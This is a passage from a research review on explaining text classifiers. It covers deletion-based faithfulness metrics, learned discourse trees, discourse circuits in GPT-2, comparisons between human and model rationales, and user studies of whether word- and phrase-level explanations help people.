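The best unit also depends on the attribution method. *Tokengeist* (2026) traces a language model's replies back to earlier parts of a conversation. With attention weights, sentences worked better because averaging over a sentence dilutes the high weights on punctuation. Words worked better with another method, AttnTrace, and raised the share of true sources it found by 0.28 on one dataset. Both results came from the same model, so they cannot identify a single unit in which that model processes text.

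### Testing the reasons people give

Human rationales can also be used to check these tests. In *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) applied deletion tests to rationales from six datasets. Three of the datasets involve labelling a single text, and the other three involve comparing a text with a claim, question or second sentence. They measured sufficiency as 1 minus the fall in probability, so 1 is the best score on both measures.

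Some rationales failed because the annotator had left something out. In other cases the rationale was reasonable and the score was misleading:

| Text | Human rationale | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A claim about the year an album came out, with a passage giving the date | Omits the album's title | 0.005 | 0.224 | The rationale lacks needed information |
| A comment containing two personal attacks | Marks only one | 1.0 | 0.001 | The other attack is enough for the same label |
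| A man "sits" in one sentence and is "laying" down in the other | Marks the two verbs | 0.002 | 0.999 | The classifier had not learned that they conflict |
| A harmless comment | Marks nothing | 0.971 | 0.0 | The classifier answers "no attack" even for an empty text |

To correct the last kind of error, Carton and colleagues measure how far the probability falls when the whole text is removed. They then rescale sufficiency so that an empty rationale scores 0 and a rationale that preserves the full probability scores 1:

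$$\text{normalised sufficiency}=\frac{S(r)-S(\varnothing)}{1-S(\varnothing)}$$

Here $S(r)$ is the sufficiency of the rationale and $S(\varnothing)$ that of an empty text. Suppose the classifier gives its chosen label a probability of 0.95 for the full text, 0.88 for the rationale and 0.60 for an empty text. Then $S(r)=0.93$ and $S(\varnothing)=0.65$, so the normalised score is 0.28/0.35, or 0.80. The same correction divides comprehensiveness by 0.35, the fall in probability from the full text to the empty one. This accounts for the classifier's default answer, but a random baseline is still needed to account for the effect of broken clauses, which an empty text does not contain.

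Human rationales were less sufficient for RoBERTa than for logistic regression or a random forest in five of the six datasets, although RoBERTa was generally the most accurate. A better classifier may use more of the text than an annotator marks. But accuracy can rise even when the probability of the original answers falls, as it did when RoBERTa read only the rationales for questions about short passages, where its sufficiency was 0.85.

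Carton and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on rationales alone and tested it on rationales. In four of six datasets, it was more accurate than a classifier trained on full texts and tested on rationales. Human rationales therefore seemed insufficient partly because their form was unfamiliar to the classifier, even though the words contained enough information. An EDU selected by an explanation could fail a sufficiency test for the same reason.

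Their most useful result for choosing a unit comes from removing random words from each rationale. If two words matter only together, sufficiency falls quickly because the rationale needs both. Comprehensiveness falls slowly because a removed word returns to the rest of the text, where it does little on its own. If each word is enough by itself, the rationale remains sufficient without one of them, but comprehensiveness falls quickly because the returned word restores the prediction.

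In the film-review and personal-attack datasets, the curves mostly suggested redundancy. Dependence between words was clearer in tasks that compare two texts, especially questions whose answers require two to four sentences. Joint effects are the main reason to prefer larger units or links, so these results suggest a weaker case for doing so in ordinary sentiment classification than in tasks that combine pieces of evidence. However, the curves cover only the words that people marked, and may miss ways a classifier combines other words.

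### What sufficiency measures

A small fall in probability is supposed to mean that a rationale contains the information the classifier needs. Kamp and colleagues tested this in 2025 on four small transformers. They measured sufficiency in its usual form, where lower is better, using the probability of the correct label. If sufficiency captures how informative a rationale is, classifiers should learn more from rationales with low scores and identify the tokens in those rationales more easily.

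Contrary to both expectations, sufficiency had no clear relation to how well a model could learn to pick out the rationale's tokens, and good scores did not predict which texts the classifiers would label correctly. At the extremes, classifiers often did better on the texts with worse sufficiency. After training with rationales to recognise arguments on unfamiliar topics, BERT was 62 percentage points more accurate on the tenth of texts with the worst sufficiency than on the tenth with the best. The largest gap for GPT-Neo was 75 points, while ModernBERT showed almost no gap in its corresponding task.

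Kamp and colleagues conclude that the measure mainly captures the effect of the surrounding text, and propose calling it "contextual impact". In one film-review snippet, the classifier gave the words "the greatest family-oriented" a higher probability of being positive alone than in the full sentence. The score was negative because the other words pulled the prediction away from positive. The same rationale would get a different score in a more favourable sentence.

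The pattern at the extremes is partly arithmetic. With two labels, if the probability of the correct label falls by 0.6, it was at least 0.6 on the full text, so the classifier was right. If it rises by 0.6, it was at most 0.4, so the classifier was wrong. This holds for any rationale. The renaming is still apt, since the score is the difference between two probabilities and cannot show whether the rationale is strong or the context is weak.

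This matters for larger units because they include some of their own context. For all four models in the same study, rationales containing every word that any annotator marked scored better on hate speech than those containing only the words that all annotators marked. The span pairs of Sun and colleagues may have had an advantage on sufficiency for a similar reason. When a clause preserves the prediction, the classifier may be relying on the whole clause, or on one word with enough grammatical context to make the input look normal. Deleting words within the clause, with random words as a baseline, would help to distinguish the two.

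### Are learned trees discourse trees?

An explanation based on a learned tree avoids some of these problems because the tree is part of the classifier, but the tree may have nothing to do with discourse. *Learning Structured Text Representations* (2017) introduced the kind of classifier that Devatine and colleagues later adapted. The paper used sentences as the units and reported that the classifier learned plausible structures.

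Ferracane, Durrett and colleagues tested the claim on five tasks in *Evaluating Discourse in Structured Text Representations* (2019). They fixed a bug in the original program, made each sentence collect information from its children in the tree, and trained every version four times. They also trained versions without the tree over sentences. They called a tree "vacuous" if its root was one of the first two or last two sentences and every other sentence was a direct child of it.

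| Task | Accuracy with tree (%) | Accuracy without tree (%) | Tree height | Sentences with no children (%) | Vacuous trees (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings of Yelp reviews | 68.2 | 68.1 | 2.0 | 82.5 | 73 |
| Votes of speakers in Congress | 77.8 | 81.4 | 2.8 | 84.9 | 38 |
| Writing quality of science articles | 82.7 | 82.8 | 2.9 | 95.8 | 42 |
| Writing quality, with topics matched | 81.1 | 79.3 | 4.0 | 93.1 | 14 |
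| Telling original from shuffled sentence order | 94.8 | 95.1 | 2.3 | 89.2 | 100 |

The tree helped in only one task and lowered accuracy in the congressional debates. Ferracane and colleagues suspected that the classifier was using the tree's root largely to select one sentence with telling words. In Yelp reviews, the words most associated with the root included "underwhelmed" and "star", and in the debates they included "oppose" and "vote". Reviewers often state their verdict, and speakers often announce how they will vote, at the beginning or end of the text.

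The researchers then changed the classifier to encourage deeper trees. They removed a layer that had already mixed information between sentences, and passed information through four more levels of the tree. This kept the accuracy on the writing-quality task and made the trees less flat, but they still looked very different from those of an RST parser. The political news classifier includes similar changes:

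| Trees | Height | Units with no children | Average link length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing quality, original classifier | 4.0 | 93% | 0.40 |
| Writing quality, revised classifier | 9.6 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Political news, Devatine and colleagues | 6.4 | 87% | 0.35 |
| Writing quality, RST parser | 25.1 | 57% | 0.06 |

Link length is the distance between two linked units as a share of the text. RST links mostly join nearby passages, while the learned links cross about a third of the article on average. If 87% of the EDUs in a 58-EDU political article have no children, only seven or eight have any. The trees are nearly flat, with a few units collecting information from the rest. The comparison is approximate because the political trees join EDUs, the others join sentences, and the RST trees contain parser errors. But parser errors are unlikely to account for a fivefold difference in link length.

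A flat tree can still be a faithful explanation. If the classifier gives most of the weight to one EDU and a little to the others, an accurate tree should be flat. Devatine and colleagues also found that the most influential links were mostly near the root. But the evidence does not show that those links are discourse relations, or that the arrangement of the tree matters beyond the choice of root.

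One could test whether a tree of elementary discourse units (EDUs) is a faithful explanation by taking a trained classifier, keeping the root and its weight fixed, and attaching the other EDUs at random. If the labels rarely changed, "this EDU counted most" would be a more faithful explanation than the tree. Ferracane and colleagues' accuracy results suggest this, but they came from retrained classifiers, so they are less direct evidence than this test would give.

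### Finding discourse relations inside a language model

A transformer may process contrasts and causes without storing them as a tree, so poor results from learned trees do not mean that neural networks ignore discourse. In *Discursive Circuits*, Miao and Kan (2025) looked for the parts of GPT-2 medium, a 2019 language model, that process discourse. They changed the model's internal activity and observed the output.

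The researchers gave the model the beginning of a sentence and two possible endings. "Bob is hungry, so" should lead to "he goes to the canteen", while "Bob is hungry, but" should lead to "the canteen is closed". They ran the model on both versions and recorded the activations, the numbers that its components pass to one another. They then used activation patching, which meant running the "but" version again with the numbers on one connection replaced by those from the "so" run. If this made "he goes to the canteen" more likely, that connection helped to carry the effect of the connective.

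Testing every connection separately would take too long, so they estimated the effects from gradients and kept the connections with the largest average effects for each relation. These form a circuit. They measured how much of the original behaviour the circuit restored:

$$\text{share restored}=\frac{\Delta L_{\text{patched}}}{\Delta L_{\text{full}}}$$

$\Delta L$ is the model's score for the original ending minus its score for the alternative. If "he goes to the canteen" leads by 2 in the ordinary "so" run and by 1.8 after patching the "but" run, the circuit has restored 90% of that lead. Miao and Kan call this faithfulness too, but it measures how well part of a network reproduces the behaviour of the whole.

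For 13 relations from the Penn Discourse Treebank, a collection of news texts with annotated relations, circuits of about 200 connections restored roughly 90% on average. The paper estimates that this is about 0.2% of the model's connections. Random circuits of the same size restored almost nothing, and a circuit known to handle the indirect objects of verbs levelled off at around 50%. The circuits also worked on texts annotated under RST and another theory of discourse, although at first they worked less well on the second set of texts, which came from chat during an online game.

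This is the strongest evidence here that a discourse-level explanation could in principle be faithful. The model has identifiable internal connections that change its output when the discourse relation changes, and they transfer to examples labelled under other theories. An explanation that attributes the output to a contrast could therefore refer to something in the network that researchers can intervene on.

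However, the circuits do not correspond neatly to named relations. Any two of them shared 80 to 120 of their top 200 connections. Within the Penn collection, overlap did not correlate with how well one relation's circuit worked for another ($r=-0.007$). Some of the shared connections probably handle the task in general. The connections that appeared in the discourse circuits but not in circuits for features such as negation or synonyms were in the higher layers. This suggests a more abstract stage of processing, but does not establish that contrast or cause has a separate part.

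The experiment also made the relation unusually easy to detect. Every pair of prompts differed in an explicit connective, which many relations lack, so a word-level explanation could simply highlight "so" or "but". Another language model wrote the alternative endings, and one of the researchers checked 40 of them. Miao and Kan fine-tuned GPT-2 on similar examples before searching for circuits, so some of the circuitry may have developed during that training. Even after fine-tuning, the model chose the right ending only about 80% of the time.

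Most importantly, GPT-2 was completing sentences, not classifying texts. A network can represent a contrast without using it to choose a label. For example, a political classifier may represent that one clause concedes another and still base its label on the names of politicians. To show that a classifier uses the relation, researchers would need to patch the classifier itself. They would run it on "Although the acting is superb, the plot is dull" and on the version with the clauses swapped, transfer only the activity associated with the concession from one run to the other, and check whether the label changes. The same transfer between sentences without a concession would serve as the baseline.

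## Whether discourse-level explanations match human reasoning

Whether people use discourse structure to label a text is a separate question from whether a classifier does. Suppose researchers showed that a classifier uses the concession in "Although the acting is superb, the plot is dull". A discourse-level explanation of its label would then be faithful, but it would match human reasoning only if readers also weigh the two clauses against each other to reach the label. A hurried reader may see "dull" and look no further.

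People process discourse relations as they read. *When Do Discourse Markers Affect Computational Sentence Understanding?* (Li, Allein and colleagues, 2023) cites earlier work in which readers slowed down when a connective signalled the wrong relation between two clauses. The studies it reviews conflict on whether removing connectives harms comprehension, and readers can often infer the relation from what they know about the world. But readers may understand a relation without relying on it to choose a label, especially in a film review where several words already suggest the same label.

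### What readers and models mark

In the most direct comparison, Bogaert and colleagues (2026) asked 26 journalism students to read 60 short excerpts from the Belgian French-language press, label each as news or opinion, and highlight what had led them to that choice in yellow (slightly important), orange (important) or red (very important). The students were unanimous on only 16 excerpts. The researchers picked ten of these, five per class, and gave them to 16 more people from various professions, so 41 or 42 people read each one. They then fine-tuned CamemBERT 100 times on 8,000 articles, changing only the random seed, and used LRP to explain each model's labels for the same ten excerpts.

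The texts were chosen to be easy for people, but six readers labelled one news excerpt as opinion. The students had all agreed, so all six must have been among the 16 later recruits. Training in journalism may therefore change how people read even a clear case. The models were unanimous on eight excerpts. On one opinion piece, 57 models chose news, although all 42 readers chose opinion.

The researchers measured agreement with the stability score, which correlates each explanation with the average of the others. They turned the readers' colours into numbers (0, 0.33, 0.66 and 1). They then calculated the score separately for readers and for models, once with all tokens and once with only the top token of each explanation.

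| | Readers | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Shape of the explanation | A few long spans | Many short segments |
| Commonest strength of a highlight | Very important | Weak |
| Agreement on the top token | Higher than among models | Much lower than over all tokens |
| Agreement over all tokens | Tends to be lower than among models | Higher than among readers |
| More consistent on | Opinion, by a small margin | News, when all tokens count |

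Agreement among the models rose with the number of top-scoring words counted. It levelled off at 0.6 to 0.8 for news, after about 60 words, and at 0.4 to 0.5 for opinion, after about 20. Bogaert and colleagues suggest that readers find opinion easier to justify because it has clear marks of subjectivity, while the neutral style of news offers fewer consistent cues.

The readers' longer spans give some support to explanations with larger units, because a phrase or clause is closer in size to what people mark than a single token is. The interface may partly account for the length of the spans, since dragging a cursor across a phrase takes less effort than selecting words one by one. A long span also shows only that the reader thought the passage mattered, not how its parts fit together.

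### Agreement within a group and between groups

None of these scores compares a reader with a model, so readers and models can be equally consistent and still mark different words. For example, if every reader marked only the first word of a four-word text and every model marked only the last, both groups would have a perfect stability of 1, but the correlation between a reader and a model would be −0.33.

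In the study's most encouraging result, the models' stability scores moved closer to the readers' when the researchers sorted the LRP scores into the same four levels that readers had used. They tried cutting the scale into equal quarters and giving each level as many words as the readers had given it. Both methods helped, and the second helped more. Bogaert and colleagues describe this as greater similarity to human explanations, but they warn that grouping scores creates ties, which can raise a correlation without any real change in the explanations.

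In a ten-word text, one model gives two words scores of 0.95 and 0.90, and another model gives them 0.90 and 0.95. The models have different top words, so their top-word explanations have a correlation of −0.11. After grouping, both words are red in both explanations. The researchers' procedure for ties treats each red word in turn as the top word and compares it with the average of the other explanation's red words. This raises the correlation to 0.67, although neither model has changed. Grouping may make a highlighted text easier to read, but it doesn't change the order of the scores except by creating ties, so it cannot bring the model's reasons closer to a person's.

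The evidence about whether readers and models use the same clues comes from the researchers' reading of the highlighted texts. The clues overlapped in news texts. In one excerpt, both readers and models marked quotation marks and reporting clauses such as "he said on Twitter". In another, readers mostly marked the sources, dates and figures, while the models gave more weight to the quotation marks and the verb *commente* ("comments").

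Readers' markings on one opinion excerpt are the best sign that they go beyond single words. The excerpt's last three sentences all begin with *Et oui* ("And yes"), and readers marked the repetition almost every time. They largely ignored the strong adjective *absurdes*, probably because the writer had used quotation marks to distance themselves from it. The models that labelled the excerpt as opinion highlighted *absurdes*, apparently without accounting for the quotation marks. They also appeared to detect the repeated *Et oui*, but the highlighting cannot show whether they detected a pattern or just three separate phrases.

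### Connectives and evaluative verbs

In another opinion excerpt, readers gave most weight to evaluative verbs and phrases, including *gausser* ("mock"), *riposter* ("retaliate") and *feraient bien* ("would do well"). The models gave most weight to the discourse connectives *lorsque* ("when"), *toutefois* ("however") and *car* ("because"). Readers and models all labelled the excerpt as opinion. This suggests that connectives are not a simple trace of human reasoning, because if they were, readers should mark them more than models do.

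A classifier whose explanation is full of connectives may not reason as its readers do. It may have learned that *toutefois* is common in opinion pieces, much as it learned that "Thursday" is common in news. Li and colleagues found signs of this shortcut when they tested nine older methods of turning sentences into numbers, some of which ignore word order. Removing connectives raised error rates by similar amounts for methods that use word order and methods that ignore it. A method that ignores order cannot represent which clause a connective introduces, so it must treat the connective like any other word. In one set of film reviews, those containing "instead" were about three times as likely to be negative as positive.

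The readers' marks are ambiguous too. Someone who used *toutefois* to follow the argument might highlight only the verb that expressed the writer's judgement, because the connective seemed too ordinary to count as a reason. The readers' verbs and the models' connectives could even be parts of the same discourse relation.

Bhattacharyya and Wein (2026), in *For What Reason?*, show how closely the two can depend on each other. They gave two language models, LLaMA-3-8B and Mistral-7B, sentences such as "She breaks rules, so she was ___ to join the team" and asked them to fill the gap with "able" or "unable". SHAP scores for LLaMA showed that the effect of a connective depended on the verb before it:

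| First clause | Effect of "so" | Effect of "yet" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive verb, as in "studied hard" | Towards "able" | Towards "unable" |
| Negative verb, as in "breaks rules" | Towards "unable" | Towards "able" |

"So" marks a consequence in both rows, yet it favours opposite answers. A high score for "so" therefore shows that the connective mattered but not what it connected. The test is narrow. It has 30 hand-checked items and only two possible answers, and the models were completing sentences instead of classifying texts. Still, if one connective can have opposite effects in such simple sentences, a reader can learn little from a list of influential connectives in long press articles about the relations those connectives mark.

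### What highlighting cannot record

Highlighting tasks let people mark two clauses but not the discourse relation between them, such as whether one concedes a point, causes the other or outweighs it. For example, one reader might weigh a review's praise of the acting against its criticism of the plot, while another notices only the criticism, yet both could highlight "the plot is dull".

Written explanations show that people can highlight the same words for different reasons. *LITEX* (2025) examines pairs of sentences for which people had explained why the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In one pair, two people highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". One wrote that people don't usually wear the two together, and the other that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Any measure of overlap between the highlights would treat these as the same explanation.

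The researchers sorted 3,108 written explanations of 1,002 sentence pairs into eight kinds of reasoning, such as word meaning, logical conflict and knowledge of social norms. For 613 pairs (61%), people who were shown the same label used more than one kind of reasoning. The share was 78% when the second sentence followed from the first, 57% for contradictions and 48% for pairs with neither relation. One person did the sorting, but a second agreed closely on a separate sample, with a kappa of 0.86.

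People wrote these explanations after the labels were chosen, so some may be justifications rather than the reasons that produced a label. None of the eight kinds is a discourse relation. Still, the study shows that a set of highlighted words cannot be treated as the human reason for a label.

It also tested how much highlighting important words helps a language model write explanations like people's. Given only the sentences and the label, GPT-4o wrote explanations with an average semantic similarity of 0.556 to the human ones. The similarity was 0.554 when GPT-4o first highlighted the important words, and 0.608 when it was given the eight kinds of reasoning instead. Highlighting helped DeepSeek-V3 a little and made Llama-3.3-70B's explanations less like people's. The models chose these highlights themselves, so the results are weaker evidence about highlights made by people.

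### Two earlier ways around the problem

Researchers had already tried to compare classifiers with people using more than highlighted words. In *Beyond the Tip of the Iceberg*, Storks and Chai (2021) asked whether a classifier relies on the same regions of a text as people do. In one task, the classifier reads a conversation and decides whether a statement follows from it. For example, a speaker says she has a cast on her leg because she went back to an aerobics class. The other speaker says "Oh, no", and she adds that she tore the ligaments in her ankle. The statement to judge is that she tore them at the class.

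The conclusion follows from all three turns together but not from the first two or the last two. People marked the turns that the conclusion depends on, and the researchers used these marks to work out the right answer for every unbroken stretch of the conversation. A text of $N$ turns has $N+\binom{N}{2}$ such stretches, so this example has six. A classifier is strictly coherent on a text if it labels every stretch correctly, including the whole text. Lenient coherence gives partial credit by averaging accuracy over the stretches.

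Their other task was to spot the less plausible of two three-sentence stories. The table gives percentages for the best classifier on each task and for BERT:

| Task | Classifier | Accuracy | Strict coherence | Lenient coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations | BERT | 55.8 | 28.5 | 35.7 |
| Conversations | RoBERTa with extra training on a similar task | 78.5 | 50.6 | 58.2 |
| Stories | BERT | 66.7 | 42.3 | 43.7 |
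| Stories | DeBERTa | 88.4 | 59.8 | 61.8 |

Storks and Chai conclude that the classifiers often reach the right answer without the evidence people would use. The drop is large, but strict coherence is a harsh standard. A classifier that judged each of the five shorter stretches correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors, would get all five right only 59% of the time. In the conversations, the measure also favors cautious classifiers, because one that always answered "no" would be perfectly coherent whenever the statement did not follow. For the stories, the human standard is itself unreliable, because the annotators' agreement about where the implausibility lay was only 0.30.

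Unlike a highlight, this test can detect evidence that works only in combination, but it would not show how the classifier connected the turns. Two classifiers could both depend on the aerobics class and the torn ligaments, one because it inferred a cause and the other because it matched the words in the statement.

In *A Neural Approach to Discourse Relation Signal Detection*, Zeldes and Liu (2020) trained a network to predict the RST relation between two EDUs, then compared the words it depended on with the words people had marked as signals of the relation. They scored each word by masking it and measuring how much the probability of the correct relation fell, a method similar to the comprehensiveness measure for explanations.

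In a sentence saying that jokes come naturally to some people "but" are hard work for others, masking "but" lowered the network's predicted probability of contrast by 0.66. People had also marked "comes naturally" and "hard" as a contrasting pair. The network gave "hard" a score of 0.18 but did not rely on "naturally", so it seems to have learned that words like "hard" often occur in contrasts, without comparing the two phrases.

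Overall, in 40% of cases where the signal lay within the two EDUs, the network's top-scoring word was one that people had marked. In 64% of cases, at least one of its top three words was, more than 20 percentage points above random guessing. For discourse markers such as "but", the figures were 56% and 67%. In a related study, people found an average of 84% of each other's signal words, which Zeldes and Liu take as a rough ceiling.

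The network did worst on signals that require linking two places in the text. It found 73% of the words that suggest a relation by themselves, but only 46% of personal references such as pronouns, and 38% of demonstratives such as "this". Even when it found one half of a repeated or related pair, it often missed the other. This was a small network with 44% accuracy at naming relations, so these results are weak evidence about current models. But scores for individual words will still not show when a pronoun is a strong clue only because of the noun it refers to.

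The study also cautions against building explanations from connectives alone. In an earlier collection of *Wall Street Journal* articles, people found some kind of signal for over 86% of discourse relations, but a discourse marker for just under 20%.

The annotators in this study already knew the relation and marked signals of it, not reasons for labelling a whole text. A network may treat "but" as a signal of contrast, as people do, and still differ from them on whether the contrast makes an article an opinion piece.

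### Readers who see different relations

Any comparison with human reasoning also needs to allow for people reading the same passage differently. *Human Label Variation in Implicit Discourse Relation Recognition* (Yung, Ignatev and colleagues, 2026) examines pairs of sentences with no connective between them, taken from novels, Wikipedia and European Parliament debates. About ten crowdworkers per pair had each chosen a connective to fit the gap. At the finest level of detail, which has 29 possible relations, their choices covered an average of 6.3 relations per pair.

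To find out why, the researchers examined 100 pairs that the same three workers had labelled, which gave 300 choices. They sorted these into the following groups:

| Choice | Share |
|---|---|
| Matched at least one of the other two workers | 35% |
| Differed because the passage was ambiguous | 31% |
| Differed because the sentences were complex | 10% |
| Differed because the worker missed a subtle cue | 5% |
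| Seemed to be a mistake | 11% |
| Differed because of the task's design, such as an awkward connective | 8% |

In one ambiguous passage, a man lowers a window, and the next sentence mentions heavy rain and his annoyance at having no umbrella. One worker took the relation between the sentences as a concession, since the man opened the window despite the rain. Another read the whole second sentence and decided that the events were happening at the same time. Both readings are reasonable, but an explanation based on concession would match only the first.

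Workers also differed in the classes they tended to choose. One chose cause for 23% of the pairs, while another preferred to say that the second sentence added detail. A model that learned these individual habits predicted workers' choices with 84% accuracy for five broad classes, but only 44% for 17 finer ones. A model trained on the majority's choices reached 44% and 28%. Broad classes therefore look more realistic for matching one reader. For finer classes, Yung and colleagues found that predicting the distribution of choices across workers was more reliable.

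Readers often disagree about which clause an explicit connective refers to. In *Introducing corpora Hlava Cor and Hlava AD* (Nedoluzhko, Zikánová and colleagues, 2026), five Czech students read 512 passages in which a connective linked a sentence to the one before it, and chose which clause of the earlier sentence the connective referred to. All five agreed on only 38% of the passages. The figure was 48% when there were two possible clauses, compared with 6% for random choices, and 27% when there were three to ten.

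In one passage, a politician insists that reforms will continue, and the next sentence says that "however", the public takes little interest in public affairs. Some students attached "however" to the act of insisting, which makes the complaint the journalist's, while others attached it to what the politician said, which makes the complaint the politician's. For a classifier of news and opinion, this difference could decide the label. The students also wrote down their reasoning, and some who chose differently had reasoned in very similar ways.

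People agree more about which part of a passage is central than about how to name the relation between its parts. *W-RST* (2021) compares two linguists' analyses of the same 53 news articles. The linguists grouped the text identically in 1,354 places and agreed on the nucleus and satellite in 1,139 of them, or 84%. In 140 of the other 215, one linguist treated both spans as equally central and the other did not. In the remaining 75, under 6% of the total, they chose opposite spans as the nucleus. Ordinary readers would probably agree less, since these were trained analysts and the count leaves out every place where they divided the text differently. Even so, the relative importance of two clauses looks like a better target for an explanation than the exact name of the relation between them.

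### The missing experiment

No published study seems to have asked people to explain their labels through discourse relations and then compared their answers with an explanation of a classifier, though several come close. In *ToxiREX*, Schouten, Markov and Vossen (2026) had native speakers break down what a toxic comment implies: who it is about, what it claims about them, and what attitude the author takes. They then tested whether language models could produce the same analysis. These analyses are more detailed than a highlight, but they describe the meaning of a comment, not the links between its parts, and a model's analysis need not reflect how it would have labelled the comment.

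*ExplaGraphs* (2021) explains stance labels with graphs, but those graphs link concepts through common-sense relations rather than linking spans of the text. *Argumentative Explanations for Pattern-Based Text Classifiers* (2022) accounts for interactions between the word patterns a classifier looks for and correlates the resulting scores with crowdworkers' scores, but these interactions are not discourse relations either. The people who rated the stance tree judged finished explanations and did not give their own reasons. The studies that compared language models' self-marked reasons with human rationales compared marked words.

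The missing study would need some texts in which the discourse relation can change the label, such as the two versions of the sentence about acting and plot, and others in which it cannot. Readers would first label each text. They would then choose the EDUs that mattered, draw links between them, mark which EDU in each link mattered more, and pick a broad relation such as contrast or cause. They should be free to draw no links, because requiring them would assume that people reason over discourse, which is part of what the study is meant to test.

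Stated reasons can be rationalisations, so the researchers would also need to test them. They could swap the clauses around "although", show the new version to other readers, and see whether the labels change. If readers cite the concession as their reason but the labels stay the same after the swap, the concession was probably not their reason.

For the classifier, the researchers would use the same EDUs and measure the effect of each unit and each link, for example with Shapley interaction values. They would repeat this over many equivalent models, none trained on human rationales, and run the same swaps. A classifier's learned tree would not adequately replace these measurements, since the trees that Ferracane and colleagues examined mostly followed lexical cues.

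The comparison should score units, links, direction and relation names separately, because people agree on some of these more than others. Agreement between readers would give the upper bound, and agreement between randomly drawn links would give the lower bound. Six elementary discourse units (EDUs) allow 15 possible links, so two people who each drew two links at random would have at least one in common 26% of the time. Linking neighbouring EDUs would be a stricter baseline, since most discourse relations are local.

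The swaps would matter most when the two kinds of evidence conflict. A classifier's explanation might look human because it gives high scores to the same two clauses and the same link as most readers. But when the concession moves from one clause to the other, the classifier might keep its label while those readers would change theirs.

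## Whether higher-level explanations help people

An explanation can describe a classifier accurately, and even match a person's own reasons, without helping that person do anything. Whether it helps depends on the task, and researchers who call an explanation useful may have any of four tasks in mind:

| Task | What the person decides | When the person succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the output | Which label the classifier gave | The answer matches the classifier's label, right or wrong |
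| Finding errors | Whether the classifier's label is wrong | The person picks out the mislabelled texts |
| Labelling | Which label the text should have | The answer matches the true label |
| Deciding when to rely on the classifier | Whether to accept its label or do something else | The choice leads to a better result than the alternative |

Explanations that help people predict a classifier's output may not help them find its errors or decide when to rely on it. Suppose a classifier labels 80 of 100 reviews correctly, and a reader working alone would label 85 correctly. If the explanations always convince the reader that the classifier's label is right, the reader predicts all 100 outputs but finds none of the 20 errors. The reader also relies on the classifier in those 20 cases, and so now labels only 80 reviews correctly. Finding errors is also different from deciding when to rely on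 the classifier, because someone who suspects a mistake should still accept the label if their own judgement is even less likely to be right.

In *Human-Centered Evaluation of Explanations*, Boyd-Graber, Carton and colleagues (2022) urge researchers to decide who an explanation is for and what it should help that person do before choosing a test. They note that researchers in natural language processing mostly use simplified tasks, such as predicting the model's output, and cite a study which found that results on these tasks poorly predicted success in real use.

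### Predicting the output from highlighted words

Nguyen (2018), in *Comparing Automatic and Human Evaluation of Local Explanations for Text Classification*, tested whether deletion tests agree with how well people can guess a classifier's label from its explanations. A small neural network labelled film reviews as positive or negative, and newsgroup posts as coming from a group on Christianity or one on atheism. Crowdworkers saw the whole text with 10 or 20 words highlighted and guessed the network's label, knowing that the label might be wrong. The highlighted words were chosen by LIME, by the gradient, by deleting one word at a time, or at random.

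The table gives the percentage of correct guesses with ten highlighted words, averaged over the two labels:

| Source of the highlights | Film reviews, network right | Film reviews, network wrong | Newsgroup posts, network right | Newsgroup posts, network wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 57 | 47 | 66 | 51 |
| LIME | 90 | 80 | 79 | 67 |
| Deleting one word at a time | 92 | 81 | 73 | 74 |
| Gradient | 91 | 77 | 77 | 77 |

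When the network had labelled a newsgroup post correctly, people shown random highlights guessed the label correctly 66% of the time, probably because they could read the post. Highlights from word deletion raised this by only 7 points, but they added 23 points on posts the network had mislabelled. Nguyen concludes that misclassified texts are the most revealing, because readers cannot rely on their own judgement of the text.

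Nguyen then correlated each explanation's deletion score with the share of people who guessed correctly. For AOPC, the average fall in probability as words are deleted, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.37 on film reviews and from −0.16 to 0.34 on newsgroup posts. Nguyen calls the correlations moderate, but "weak" seems more accurate. Some of the weakness comes from noise, since only five people judged each explanation.

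The two measures agree much better on average. When Nguyen replaced eight of the ten highlighted words in film reviews with random ones, AOPC fell from 0.26 to 0.04 and correct guesses fell from 86% to 65%. Deletion tests can therefore distinguish a good method from a bad one, but they don't reliably predict whether a particular explanation will help its reader. In one review, the network had learned to associate names such as "quentin" and "clint" with praise. Most people guessed the wrong label because the highlights marked those names without showing whether they counted as positive or negative.

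### Words and phrases on three tasks

Nguyen tested only single words. In *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni (2019) compared words with phrases of two to four words. Their classifier was a convolutional network, an older design that searches a text for informative phrases. It labelled Amazon reviews as positive or negative, and abstracts as computer science, mathematics or physics. In every task, half of the texts were ones the classifier had mislabelled.

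In one task, people saw only the three highest-scoring words or phrases and guessed the class of the text they came from. A confident guess that matched the classifier's label scored 1, an unconfident match 0.5, and mismatches scored the same amounts below zero. The average scores were as follows:

| Method | Reviews, words | Reviews, phrases | Abstracts, words | Abstracts, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
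| Random choice | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.29 |
| LRP | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.26 | 0.44 |
| DeepLIFT, a method similar to LRP | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| LIME | 0.69 | – | 0.70 | – |
| Grad-CAM-Text, based on gradients | – | 0.65 | – | 0.53 |
| Decision trees that imitate the classifier | – | 0.64 | – | 0.51 |

Phrases beat words in every direct comparison, and Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest this is because a phrase contains more information. The results for random choices support this. On abstracts, switching from words to phrases raised the score by 0.22 for random choices, 0.18 for LRP and 0.12 for DeepLIFT. Even three random phrases from a physics paper reveal a good deal about its subject. Only LRP on reviews gained more from phrases than random choices did. LIME, the best method overall, used single words, so the choice of method mattered more than the size of the unit.

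Phrases have better support from another task. People compared explanations from a good classifier and a worse one, then chose the more reasonable classifier. On abstracts that both classifiers had labelled correctly, LRP scored 0.24 with phrases and −0.01 with words, while random phrases did worse than random words. LRP's advantage with phrases disappeared when both classifiers were wrong. Only one person answered each question. On reviews, no method was significantly better than chance.

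The remaining task used predictions the classifier was unsure about. People saw the classifier's probabilities and the evidence for and against the predicted label, but not the text, and guessed the true label. LIME scored only 0.02 on reviews and −0.02 on abstracts, although it conveyed the classifier's label well. LRP with phrases scored highest on abstracts, at 0.17. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni suggest that LIME found good evidence for both sides and left people undecided.

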